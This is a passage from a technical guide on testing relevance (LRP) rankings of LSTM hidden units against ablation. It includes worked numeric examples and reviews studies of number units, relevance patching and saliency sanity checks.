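| Both set to zero | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

The falls also add up, because the gates are fixed and there is no tanh. The target is then a linear function of the two states at step 2:

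```
F = 1 · c_A + 2 · c_B − 0.6
```

B's coefficient is its forget gate times its readout weight, or 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the −0.6 comes from the writes at step 3. Each state's relevance is its value times its coefficient, so setting the value to zero removes exactly that amount from the output.

In a real LSTM, the same is true of the top layer's outputs at the last step, because the readout is linear. An ablation test on those outputs cannot fail, so passing it is not evidence for LRP.

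At earlier steps, the equality fails for two reasons. First, a unit's output feeds the gates of the other units. Suppose B's forget gate is 0.5 with A's output at step 2 and would be 0.1 without it. Zeroing A's state then also erases most of B's memory, and the target falls by 1.56, but the signal-take-all rule still gives A a relevance of 0.6.

The tanh can also make LRP scores differ from the effects of ablation. Suppose two units in a lower layer each add 1 to the weighted sum of a candidate in the upper layer, and the target equals that candidate. The candidate is tanh(2), or 0.96, and LRP gives each unit 0.48. Removing one unit leaves tanh(1), or 0.76, so the target falls by only 0.20. Removing both lowers it by the full 0.96. Ablating one unit alone makes it look less important than its LRP score suggests, because the other unit still produces most of the candidate's value.

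An analyst can separate the two causes by repeating the ablation with every gate held at its original value. The difference between the two runs is the effect that passes through the gates. Any remaining gap between relevance and effect comes from the tanh functions, apart from what the stabilizers absorb.

### The test protocol

A full test of a ranking has six steps:

1. Compute the ranking on one set of prompts, and keep other prompts, with different nouns and verbs, for the test.
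2. On the held-out prompts, ablate the top unit and record the target. Then ablate the top two together, the top three, and so on.
3. Plot the average target against the number of units ablated. Do the same from the bottom of the list, where removing units with negative relevance should raise the target.
4. Repeat the test with the units in other orders, for comparison.
5. Keep only the top units and replace all the others, to see whether the top units are enough to produce the behaviour.
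6. Measure how much the ablations damage outputs that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at the start. The plot should show the target as well as accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which verb form has the higher logit. For example, if ablation reduces the logit difference from 5 to 1 on every prompt, accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

Random order is the easiest comparison to beat, since most units have little to do with any one behaviour. Comparing with an ordering by absolute activation shows whether relevance adds anything to knowing which units are active. Gradient × activation takes one backward pass, as LRP does, so LRP's special rules are justified only if LRP's curve falls faster.

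The most demanding comparison is single-unit ablation, which ranks each unit by how far the target falls when only that unit is ablated. For a layer of 650 units, this takes 650 extra runs per prompt. It also has an advantage in the test, as occlusion had in the word-deletion tests, because it ranks units by the same operation that the test performs. If LRP comes close, it can replace single-unit ablation and use much less computation. LRP could do better when many units are removed together, because single-unit ablation underrates units that can compensate for one another.

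For step 5, researchers often report a score called faithfulness:

```
faithfulness = (F_kept − F_none) / (F_full − F_none)
```

F_full is the target in the intact model, F_none is the target with every unit replaced, and F_kept is the target with only the top units intact. If these are 4, 0.5 and 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the top units can produce most of the behaviour. The same formula applies when the analyst removes the top units and keeps the rest. If the target is then 1.9, the remaining units score 0.4. The two scores add up to more than 1, which means the other units can partly replace the top ones.

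Step 6 matters because ablating a unit that the whole model relies on will harm agreement along with everything else. The analyst can check the probability that the ablated model gives to the actual next word in ordinary text, or its choice between "he" and "she". Ablating a unit specific to agreement should leave both nearly unchanged.

### Zero, average or another prompt's value

In a linear network, replacing a unit's value v with r lowers the target by the unit's relevance times (v − r)/v. Replacing v with zero therefore lowers the target by the relevance itself, but replacing it with the unit's average can give a very different result. Suppose that over all prompts, A's average state at step 2 is −0.3 and B's is 0.4.

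| Unit | Value | Relevance | Fall with zero | Fall with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Neuron B ranks first when activations are replaced with zero, but A ranks first when they are replaced with their averages, even though everything is linear. To test LRP fairly with average replacement, the analyst should multiply each neuron's relevance by (v − r)/v before ranking, where v is the neuron's original activation and r is its replacement.

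Setting a unit to zero is simple, but the unit may never be zero in normal use. Replacing its value with its average is more typical of normal use and removes only what distinguishes this prompt from the others. A unit that supports "are" equally on every prompt can therefore have high relevance but no effect when replaced with its average. For agreement, the average should cover equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, or it will carry information about grammatical number.

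A third option, called activation patching, is to take the replacement value from a matched prompt. For example, a unit processing "The keys on the table" receives the value it has for "The key on the table". This isolates the information that differs between the two prompts.

The analyst also has to choose when to ablate. Zeroing B's state at step 2 of the trace lowers the target more than zeroing A's. But holding a unit's state at zero throughout lowers the target by 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks first. Neither result matches the relevances summed over time, which were 2.0 for each unit. Testing a score for one time step requires ablating the unit at that step.

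The ablation should also change the value the analyst scored. Zeroing only a unit's output, for example, leaves its memory intact for later steps. B's write at step 3 has a relevance of −0.8. To test that score, the analyst should zero the write, which raises the target by 0.8.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

The best-known ablation study of a recurrent language model is by Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They tested an LSTM of the same kind as Hao's, trained on Wikipedia. They built seven sentence templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test.

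Two units stood out, both in the second layer: unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones.

| Words before the verb | Unit set to zero | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars | 776 | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| The boys near Pat | 776 | 68.9 | 39.9 |
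| The boys openly and deliberately | 776 | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| The boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 988 | 98.7 | 82.0 |

Ablating one unit reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance (50 per cent) on several of the hardest sentences. No other unit had a comparable effect. On a separate set of natural sentences, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while ablating unit 988 had no similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully controlled sentences, since a mixed collection can hide what a unit does.

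The gates of both units behave as expected for a memory of grammatical number. The input gate opens at the subject and then mostly closes, so a later noun cannot overwrite the stored value. The forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb. Both units store number as a negative value, and their readout weights have the matching signs. Unit 988, for example, has negative weights to singular verbs, so its negative output raises their logits. Ranking units by signed activation would put both near the bottom, but their relevance at the last step is positive because it is the product of a negative output and a negative weight.

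Ablating either of the two long-range units had little effect on accuracy when the subject stood next to the verb or only one or two adverbs came between them. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network, but only until the next noun appeared. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that hold the number of the most recent noun. When they ablated these ten, with or without the long-range units, accuracy on these easy sentences fell significantly more than in 1,000 ablations of random sets of the same size.

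Ablating units 776 and 988 did not harm agreement in the short sentences, which shows that the model does not need these units for every kind of agreement. But all of these tests concern agreement, so they don't show whether the ablation damages the model's other predictions.

### The same test in twenty Italian models

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues came closer to the full protocol in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They took 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights, ranked all 1,300 units in each by single-unit ablation, then removed the top one to ten units together.

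For a plural subject followed by a singular noun, average performance fell to chance after two units were removed, and every model reached chance with fewer than four removed. With more units removed, all 20 models did worse than chance. Lakretz and colleagues explain this as a default preference for singular verbs that determines the choice once the plural signal is gone. Performance was better throughout when the subject was singular and the other noun plural.

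They repeated the experiment with gender, using sentences such as "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), where the adjective has to match "bambino". Performance was close to chance after they removed three units, on average. Unlike with number, they saw no strong default towards one gender.

In 7 of these 20 models, the top unit for number was also less specialised, with one sign for singular subjects and the opposite sign for plural ones, instead of responding to only one of them. Zero lies between the two values of such a unit. By contrast, a unit that is active only for singular subjects may already be close to zero for plural ones, so zeroing it would hardly change the plural case.

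### A unit that controls the number units

The number units need a signal that controls when they store the subject's number and when they release it. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model on the units' outputs to predict how many phrases were still open at each word of a sentence. The model explained 85 per cent of the variation, and a small group of units had especially high weights.

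Ablating this group reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size in four of five tests on harder sentences. In the fifth, "The boys near the car", the difference was just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.052).

One member of the group, unit 1150, becomes active at the subject and stays active until the verb, even when other nouns and verbs come in between. Its activity then drops abruptly. Its connections to the gates of the number units are among the strongest those gates receive. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep their stored values and new nouns have little effect. When its activity turns negative, the effect reverses and the number units can update.

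The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates comes from the weights and the timing. Lakretz and colleagues ablated the syntax units as a group, which does not isolate the contribution of unit 1150. Ablating units one at a time identified the two number units but not unit 1150, and signal-take-all would pass no relevance along unit 1150's connections to the number units' gates. A test of a ranking from either method therefore needs to include units found in other ways.

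### Influence paths and a test of sufficiency

Lu and colleagues used gradients to find units 125 and 337 of the second layer, counting from zero, which are the same neurons as units 776 and 988. Agreement between such different methods makes it unlikely that either result is an artefact of its method.

But ablation and the influence analysis disagree on two details. In the ablation tests, each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, whereas in the influence analysis both units mattered for singular and plural subjects. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because zero is not a neutral value for number. The influence analysis also ranked both units at the top when the subject was right next to the verb, although ablating them did not reduce accuracy in those sentences. These findings are compatible because the two units can supply part of the logit difference in short sentences while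 the other number units supply enough to keep the correct verb ahead.

Lu and colleagues also tested sufficiency. They kept only the candidates at the subject, in both layers, and set all other candidates and all gates to their averages over the sentences. They used averages because gates set to zero would stop working. They repeated the test for the noun between the subject and the verb, then did the reverse, replacing only the candidates at one or both nouns.

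| What stays intact | "The boy near the car" (%) | With an added adverb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 96 |
| Only the subject's candidates | 70 | 69 |
| Only the other noun's candidates | 48 | 50 |
| Only the candidates at both nouns | 68 | 71 |
| Everything except the subject's candidates | 51 | 55 |
| Everything except the other noun's candidates | 93 | 99 |

The figures are average accuracies over all combinations of singular and plural. Without the subject's candidates, accuracy falls almost to chance even though all the gates still respond to the subject. The subject's number must therefore enter the memory mainly through the candidates, the route that signal-take-all follows. Keeping only those candidates recovers only part of the accuracy, so the gates or the other words also contribute.

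Removing the other noun's candidate neurons improves the model's accuracy. Most of the gain comes from sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. For "The boy near the cars", accuracy rises from 74 to 94 per cent. Removing components with negative relevance should produce this pattern.

The test kept or replaced the candidates of every unit in both layers at once, so it does not show that units 776 and 988 would be sufficient by themselves.

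### Whether LRP recovers the number units

No published study appears to have tested whether LRP recovers units 776 and 988. Poerner et al. and Hao both applied LRP to agreement in LSTMs, but they scored the input words rather than the hidden neurons.

The Italian study comes close to a partial test. Lakretz and colleagues took the ten units that ranked highest by ablation in one model and multiplied each unit's readout weights by its average output just before the verb. When the target is the logit difference, the gap between a unit's products for plural and singular verbs is its average relevance at the last step. Only the first four units showed a clear gap, and the products became smaller further down the ablation ranking.

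Relevance and ablation therefore roughly agree on the order of those ten units. But the comparison included only units that ablation had already selected, so other units could have high relevance and little effect when removed. It also covers only the last step.

A proper test would run LRP on the English model, with the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one as the target. It would then rank the second layer's cell states at "near" in "The boys near the car". Unit 776 should rank near the top for this sentence, and unit 988 for "The boy near the cars". At the last word, the short-range units encode the number of the wrong noun, so they should have negative relevance. Ablating units from each end of the ranking would then show whether LRP found anything that single-unit ablation missed.

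### Evidence from transformers

The closest tests of LRP on a model's internal values come from transformers, which have no recurrent memory. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use LRP to predict the result of activation patching without running it for every component. For a component with value n, relevance R and a value n′ on the matched prompt, the two gradient-like estimates of the change in the target are

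```
attribution patching   (n′ − n) · gradient
relevance patching     (n′ − n) · R / n
```

When n is a vector, the products are summed over its entries. Relevance patching uses the earlier correction for a replacement value but reverses the correction's sign, because it predicts the change in the output rather than the fall. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each component.

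Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates for whole components with the results of actual patching, on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models. Relevance patching was consistently closer to those results. Its advantage was large for feed-forward layer (MLP) outputs and for the running sum that links the layers, but smaller for attention outputs.

They also looked for the parts of a small transformer, Pythia-70M, that produce subject–verb agreement. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. About 100 of these features accounted for most of the performance, but it took about 1,500 individual neurons to explain half of it. By that measure, a ranking of neurons would be of little use for explaining agreement in a transformer.

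Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more encouraging result with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They applied relevance patching to individual MLP neurons. For each of four types of agreement sentence, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the ranking on 40 held-out pairs. They first kept the top neurons, set the rest to their averages and measured faithfulness. Then they removed the top neurons instead.

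About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness was nearly perfect, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the behaviour. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two neurons here, much as an unrolled LSTM has a copy of each unit at every time step.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work needed many more neurons partly because it measured the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct roles. An LSTM's gates and tanh functions also act on each unit separately, so the same argument could apply there, but none of these studies tested it.

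Relevance patching also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients to reach the same faithfulness, and it used one backward pass instead of ten. The advantage held when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by ordinary relevance, without a matched prompt, and it held whether they replaced the removed neurons with their averages or with zero.

The comparison was less thorough than the protocol above. For single neurons, LRP was compared only with integrated gradients, not with random order, activation or single-neuron ablation. Arora and colleagues included a random order in a separate benchmark of larger components, where the score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness. Relevance patching, which uses LRP, scored 0.08, much better than random order at 0.74 but no better than a plain gradient method, which also scored 0.08.

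They also multiplied the activation of one highly ranked neuron by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Scaling a neuron is a useful addition to ablation because it shows whether the output changes steadily with the neuron's value or only when that value is extreme.

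## Where a relevance ranking misleads

A ranking can mislead even when the analyst has applied every rule correctly and the relevances add up to the target. The analyst can recognise most of these failures by a pattern in the scores or in the results of an ablation test.

### Units that act through gates

Suppose the three-step trace has a third unit, G, with no weight to any word or to any candidate. Its output at step 2 affects only A's forget gate at step 3. That output adds 10 to the gate's bias of −4, so the weighted sum is 6 and the gate is almost fully open. Setting G's output to zero leaves a sum of −4, which almost closes the gate. A then loses the 0.6 it stored at step 1 and keeps only its last write of 0.2, so the target falls from 1.2 to about 0.6.

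| Method | Score for G |
|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.015 |
| Half rule | 0.5 |
| Ablation | 0.6 |

Signal-take-all gives G no relevance because it passes none to gates. Gradient × activation gives G almost none, because the gate is almost fully open and its slope there is close to zero. The half rule gives the gate 0.3 and divides it between G and the bias in proportion to their contributions, 10 and −4, so G receives 0.5 and the bias −0.2. G's share is close to the effect of ablating it, which lowers the target by about 0.6, but only by coincidence. If the contributions were 16 and −10, G would receive 0.8, while the effect of ablating it would still be about 0.6.

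The language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied seems to contain such a unit. Unit 1150 appears to control when the two number units store and release the subject's number. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. Unlike those of the number units, its readout weights don't clearly differ between singular and plural verbs, so it should have little relevance at the last step when the target is the difference between two verb forms. It could still receive some relevance at earlier steps through the candidates, but Lakretz and colleagues examined only its connections to the input and forget gates.

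The number units also act on each other through gates. Their outputs are negative between the subject and the verb, and each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates. An active number unit therefore pushes the other's gates towards closing, which helps keep a contradictory signal out of the readout. Signal-take-all assigns the active unit no relevance for this effect.

The usual defence of the rule is that gates regulate content but are not content themselves. In the example, removing A's memory, G's gate or both lowers the target by the same 0.6. Crediting each with the full 0.6 would count it twice, so a method that conserves relevance has to choose one or split the credit. Choosing A makes sense for finding which units carried the plural to the verb, but it is wrong for finding which units the model needs or why it used one noun rather than another. Pruning the units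 with the lowest relevance would delete G and lose half of the target.

The analyst can find units like G by running a second backward pass. After the first pass has put A near the top, the second starts from the weighted sum inside A's forget gate at step 3. G then has a relevance of 10 and the bias −4, so G ranks first. These scores are on that gate's own scale, so the analyst still needs an ablation to measure how much the gate affects the original target. MambaLIFT's separate share for selection has a similar purpose in state-space models.

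### Large contributions that cancel

Suppose the third unit is C, with a forget gate of 1 and a readout weight of 10. It writes 0.9 to its cell state at step 1, nothing at step 2 and −0.88 at step 3. Its final cell state is 0.02, which raises the target by 0.2 to 1.4.

| Unit | Cell state at the last step | Cell state at step 2 | Writes, signed sum | Writes, absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
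| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 17.8 |

All the entries are relevances. C ranks last at the end of the sentence, but at step 2 its relevance is more than six times the whole target.

The epsilon rule's arithmetic is sound here, even though it divides by a final cell state of only 0.02. The relevance it divides is also small, at 0.2, and the ratio of the two is the readout weight of 10. Deleting C's first write would lower the target by 9. A small denominator produces spurious scores when the relevance doesn't shrink along with it, which can happen at half-open gates under rules that give relevance to gates.

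C's scores are therefore correct, but they can mean two things. C may have recorded strong evidence for the target and then equally strong evidence against it, as when a reviewer praises a film and then takes the praise back. Or C may add an amount early in every sentence and remove it later, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A matched prompt can distinguish these cases. If C adds and removes the same amounts after "key" as after "keys", subtracting one prompt's scores from the other's leaves zero.

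A larger stabilizer makes the heatmap look less extreme by discarding relevance. With a stabilizer of 0.02 at C's final cell state, the two parts shrink to 4.5 and −4.4, and half of C's relevance of 0.2 disappears. With 0.18, they shrink to 0.9 and −0.88, and nine tenths of it disappears. That stabilizer would reduce the relevance of A's memory at step 2 only from 0.6 to 0.49. Arras and colleagues note that the stabilizer absorbs relevance when contributions are "weak or contradictory", but the remaining scores do not show which applied. It is more informative to keep the stabilizer small, or run the pass without division, and report the signed and absolute sums together. The signed sum equals the absolute sum for A but is about 1 per cent of it for C. The opposite failure occurred in Hao's hand-built counter, where a memory of exactly zero made a program return blank scores.

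Two units can also cancel each other. If they contribute 3 and −2.9 to the same candidate, one may rank at the top of the list and the other at the bottom. Ablating either one alone has a large effect, but ablating both has almost none. In an LSTM with only positive writes, the cancellation moves from the memory to the readout, where it appears as two units with opposite scores.

### Behaviour that comes from biases

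Sometimes most of the target doesn't come from the hidden units. Lakretz and colleagues point out that plural verb forms are almost always more frequent in English than singular ones, because the plural form is also the infinitive. A model that falls back on word frequency will therefore tend to choose the plural, and it could store this preference in the readout biases.

A relevance ranking can make hidden units look more important than they are when the biases supply much of the target. If the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals 3, of which the biases supply 2 and the units 1, a unit with a relevance of 0.5 supplies half of the units' contribution but only a sixth of the target. The conservation check doesn't reveal this because its total includes the biases. Spreading the biases' share evenly over 650 units adds about 0.003 to each, which leaves the order unchanged and makes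 the units appear to account for the whole target.

A unit can also rank highly because of its bias. If a candidate's weighted sum is 1, with 0.9 from its bias and 0.1 from the current word, nine tenths of the write's relevance goes to the bias. The unit then has a bright row in the heatmap of hidden units, while the heatmap of words stays pale. Ablating the unit with its average value can reveal this problem, but ablating it with zero does not.

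The simplest remedy is to give the biases their own rows in the ranking, one for the readout and one for each layer's candidates. Subtracting a matched prompt's scores removes the readout bias exactly, because it is the same for both prompts. Gate biases need a separate check, because a bias that holds a forget gate open preserves the memory just as G does, and signal-take-all gives it no relevance for the same reason.

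### Several units that do the same work

Suppose two units in a lower layer each add 4 to the weighted sum of a candidate in the upper layer, and the target equals that candidate. The target is tanh(8), almost exactly 1, with both units and tanh(4), or 0.999, with only one. LRP gives each unit a relevance of 0.5. Ablating either one lowers the target by less than 0.001, while ablating both lowers it by 1.

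LRP correctly assigns relevance to both units, since both helped produce the candidate, but single-unit ablation would rank them last.

Redundancy can distort a relevance ranking too. If ten units share a contribution of 2.0 equally, each has a score of 0.2 and ranks below a single unit with 0.3, even though the group contributes much more. This could happen with the ten short-range number units in the model that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

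Redundant units can also disagree. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units were almost always correct, even when the model chose the wrong verb form. They suggested that the short-range units may have interfered, but left this for future work. If so, the top of the ranking for such a sentence would contain a unit that worked properly, and units at the negative end would have caused the mistake, possibly several with modest scores.

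A network may also contain backup units that become active only when another unit stops working. Such a unit has no relevance in the intact network, because relevance describes the forward pass that took place. Ablation changes that pass. For example, zeroing one of the two long-range number units removes its input to the other's gates, so the other may behave differently from then on.

Ablating units in groups can reveal redundancy. A layer of 650 units has 210,925 pairs, which is too many to test on every prompt, but the top 20 units have only 190. For each pair, the analyst can compare the effect of removing both units with the sum of their separate effects. In the example, removing both has an effect of 1, while the separate effects add up to less than 0.002. Units whose relevance rises and falls together across prompts are good candidates for larger groups. To look for backup units,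 the analyst can ablate the top unit, recompute the ranking and see which units have moved up.

### Shared units and distributed features

Lakretz and colleagues distinguish local and sparse codes, in which one or a few units carry a piece of information, from distributed codes, in which many units carry it together. They cite Radford and colleagues, who found a single unit for sentiment, and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, who found one that tracked boundaries between parts of words. The model Lakretz and colleagues studied used both kinds of code for grammatical number.

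A ranking produces an ordered list in either case, so the existence of a top unit is not evidence for a local code. One way to measure how concentrated the scores are is

```
effective number of units = (Σₖ |Rₖ|)² / Σₖ Rₖ²
```

The effective number of units sharing the relevance is 1 if one unit has all of it and 650 if 650 units share it equally. For A and B at the last step of the trace, it is 1.2² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 1.8. When this number is in the hundreds, small differences between prompts can change which unit ranks first.

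A feature may also lie along a direction, meaning a fixed combination of unit values. Suppose two units have outputs of 1.2 and 1.6 and readout weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their relevances are 0.72 and 1.28, so the contribution appears to be divided between them. But the pair of outputs is 2 times the direction (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the axes to make that direction a single unit would leave the target unchanged, but that unit would have an output of 2, a weight of 1 and a relevance of 2, and the other unit would have a relevance of 0.

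An LSTM's gates and tanh functions act on each unit separately, so the whole network cannot be rotated this freely. Still, the analyst can score a direction as well as a unit. For a direction u of length 1,

```
R(u) = (u · h) · (u · m)      where  mₖ = Rₖ / hₖ
```

The vector h contains the unit outputs, and m contains each unit's relevance divided by its output. In the example, u · h is 2 and u · m is 1, so the direction u receives the full relevance of 2. The scores of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the same total as the scores of the units. To find a direction for grammatical number, the analyst can subtract the average state after singular subjects from the average state after plural ones and scale the result to length 1. The analyst can then test whether the model uses this direction by removing only the state's component along it.

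The reverse problem arises when a unit serves many outputs. A unit with high relevance for "are" minus "is" may have equally high relevance for "he" minus "she" or for the choice between two nouns. The readout weights give a quick indication of how specific a unit is. Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights from each number unit to all the verbs in their data and found that the singular and plural forms separated clearly, while two arbitrary units showed no such separation. Ranking the units for several unrelated targets is a broader check because it also covers earlier steps and lower layers.

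A unit can also serve different purposes at different times. Lakretz and colleagues made no precise predictions about the number units at points unrelated to the agreement task, so these units may hold something else there. A label such as "plural unit" therefore applies only to the sentence types and time steps the analyst has tested.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the weights

A more general criticism is that some explanation methods produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, from the output down, and checking whether the heatmap changed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, gave practically the same heatmap throughout.

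Randomising several blocks of layers left the outline of a bird visible in the gradient × input heatmap. But the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A heatmap can therefore look much the same even when its ranking has changed completely.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP itself. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested several versions of it, most of which treat positive and negative contributions separately:

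```
Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺  −  β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] · Rⱼ      with  α − β = 1
```

The superscript + keeps only positive contributions, and − keeps only negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions, so neuron D in the first worked example would receive no relevance.

Sixt and colleagues proved that when a propagation rule makes every share of relevance positive or zero, passing relevance through many layers usually makes the result independent of where it started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely on one neuron is split 50.4 per cent to 49.6 per cent, so the result barely depends on which neuron that was.

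| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first neuron | All relevance starts at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, it hardly matters which output the analyst chose to explain.

Sixt and colleagues measured this in a small image network and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, passed two such random vectors back through the network, and compared their directions at each earlier layer.

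| LRP rule | Did different starting vectors converge? |
|---|---|
| Epsilon rule without a stabilizer | No |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, among the fastest |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Epsilon rule in dense layers, α and β in convolution layers | Yes, once the pass reached the convolution layers |

The converging methods produced almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. On VGG-16, the α = 1 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" barely differed. Contrastive versions subtract one heatmap from another, but Sixt and colleagues found that this does not remove the convergence. Using a difference of two logits as the target would not fix a converging rule either.

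*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another explanation for the same family of rules, which includes LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, filtering out negative terms produces a heatmap close to the input itself. In their view, these heatmaps show which input information the network uses, and the values should not be read as scores. A similar rule for hidden units might largely reproduce their activations, which is another reason to compare a relevance ranking with a ranking by activation.

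### Replies to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, object to using the test to rank explanation methods. They accept that an explanation should change when the weights change, but argue that the amount of change is a poor measure of quality, for two reasons.

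A method that returned random numbers would score very well on a test that rewards low similarity between heatmaps, because the usual similarity measure is lowest when two heatmaps are unrelated. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient methods do well on such a test.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the computation intact. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep a large influence under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula showing that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of making a larger positive contribution. A faithful heatmap should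 therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with occlusion on three image networks and 1,000 images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods in the randomisation test, but clearly beat them at finding image regions that affected the prediction. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as pass or fail, and with signed scores. They explain why a heatmap might stay partly the same after randomisation, but not why heatmaps for two different classes should be almost identical, which is the more serious finding for anyone ranking units for a chosen output.

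Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead changes the explanation. Its method computes relevance for every output. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen output only if no other output gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other output gives it a lower one. With the gradient × input version, the heatmap went almost blank when any layer had random weights. That is reassuring about random networks, but it doesn't show that the scores for a trained network are correct.

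### Whether the criticism reaches LSTMs

The proof by Sixt and colleagues doesn't apply to most LSTM studies, which use the epsilon rule with signal-take-all and so keep negative shares. Sixt and colleagues make this distinction themselves, noting that the one recurrent study they knew of, the 2017 work on film reviews, used the epsilon rule. They expected positive-only rules to converge in an unrolled network too, but left measuring how LSTMs and GRUs behave to further work.

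An LSTM's memory passes relevance from a unit only to itself, so relevance mixes between units only through the candidates. This could keep different relevance vectors distinct. But an unrolled network uses the same recurrent weights at every step, and repeated multiplication by one matrix tends to turn different vectors towards the same line, even if the matrix has negative entries. The gates and activations change from word to word, so this may not happen, but the possibility is a reason to check for it in long sequences.

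Rankings for different targets don't converge in the top layer at the last step, because relevance there is each neuron's output times its readout weight, and changing the target changes the weights. Any convergence would appear at earlier words and in lower layers. The risk is greater in programs that split relevance among the terms of a sum in proportion to their absolute size, as the addition rule in DynamicLRP's example does, because all the shares are positive.

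Results on text are only partly reassuring. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify film reviews. When they randomised its weights, the new word scores had almost no similarity to the old ones. With an image model, the structure of the input was still visible after randomisation.

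They trace the difference to multiplication by the input. In an image, this copies the picture into the heatmap. In a text, the analyst adds the scores over the dimensions of a word's embedding, where positive and negative values tend to cancel. Scores for hidden units are not summed this way, so their heatmap may behave more like an image's and reproduce the pattern of activations. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplier. For hidden units, this means comparing each unit's relevance with its relevance divided by its activation.

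Randomising an LSTM's weights to test the relevance scores of its hidden units is a problem if the randomised layer contains those units. Unit 776, for example, would no longer be the same unit, so its old and new scores would not be comparable. It is better to score units in a lower layer and randomise only the layers above it.

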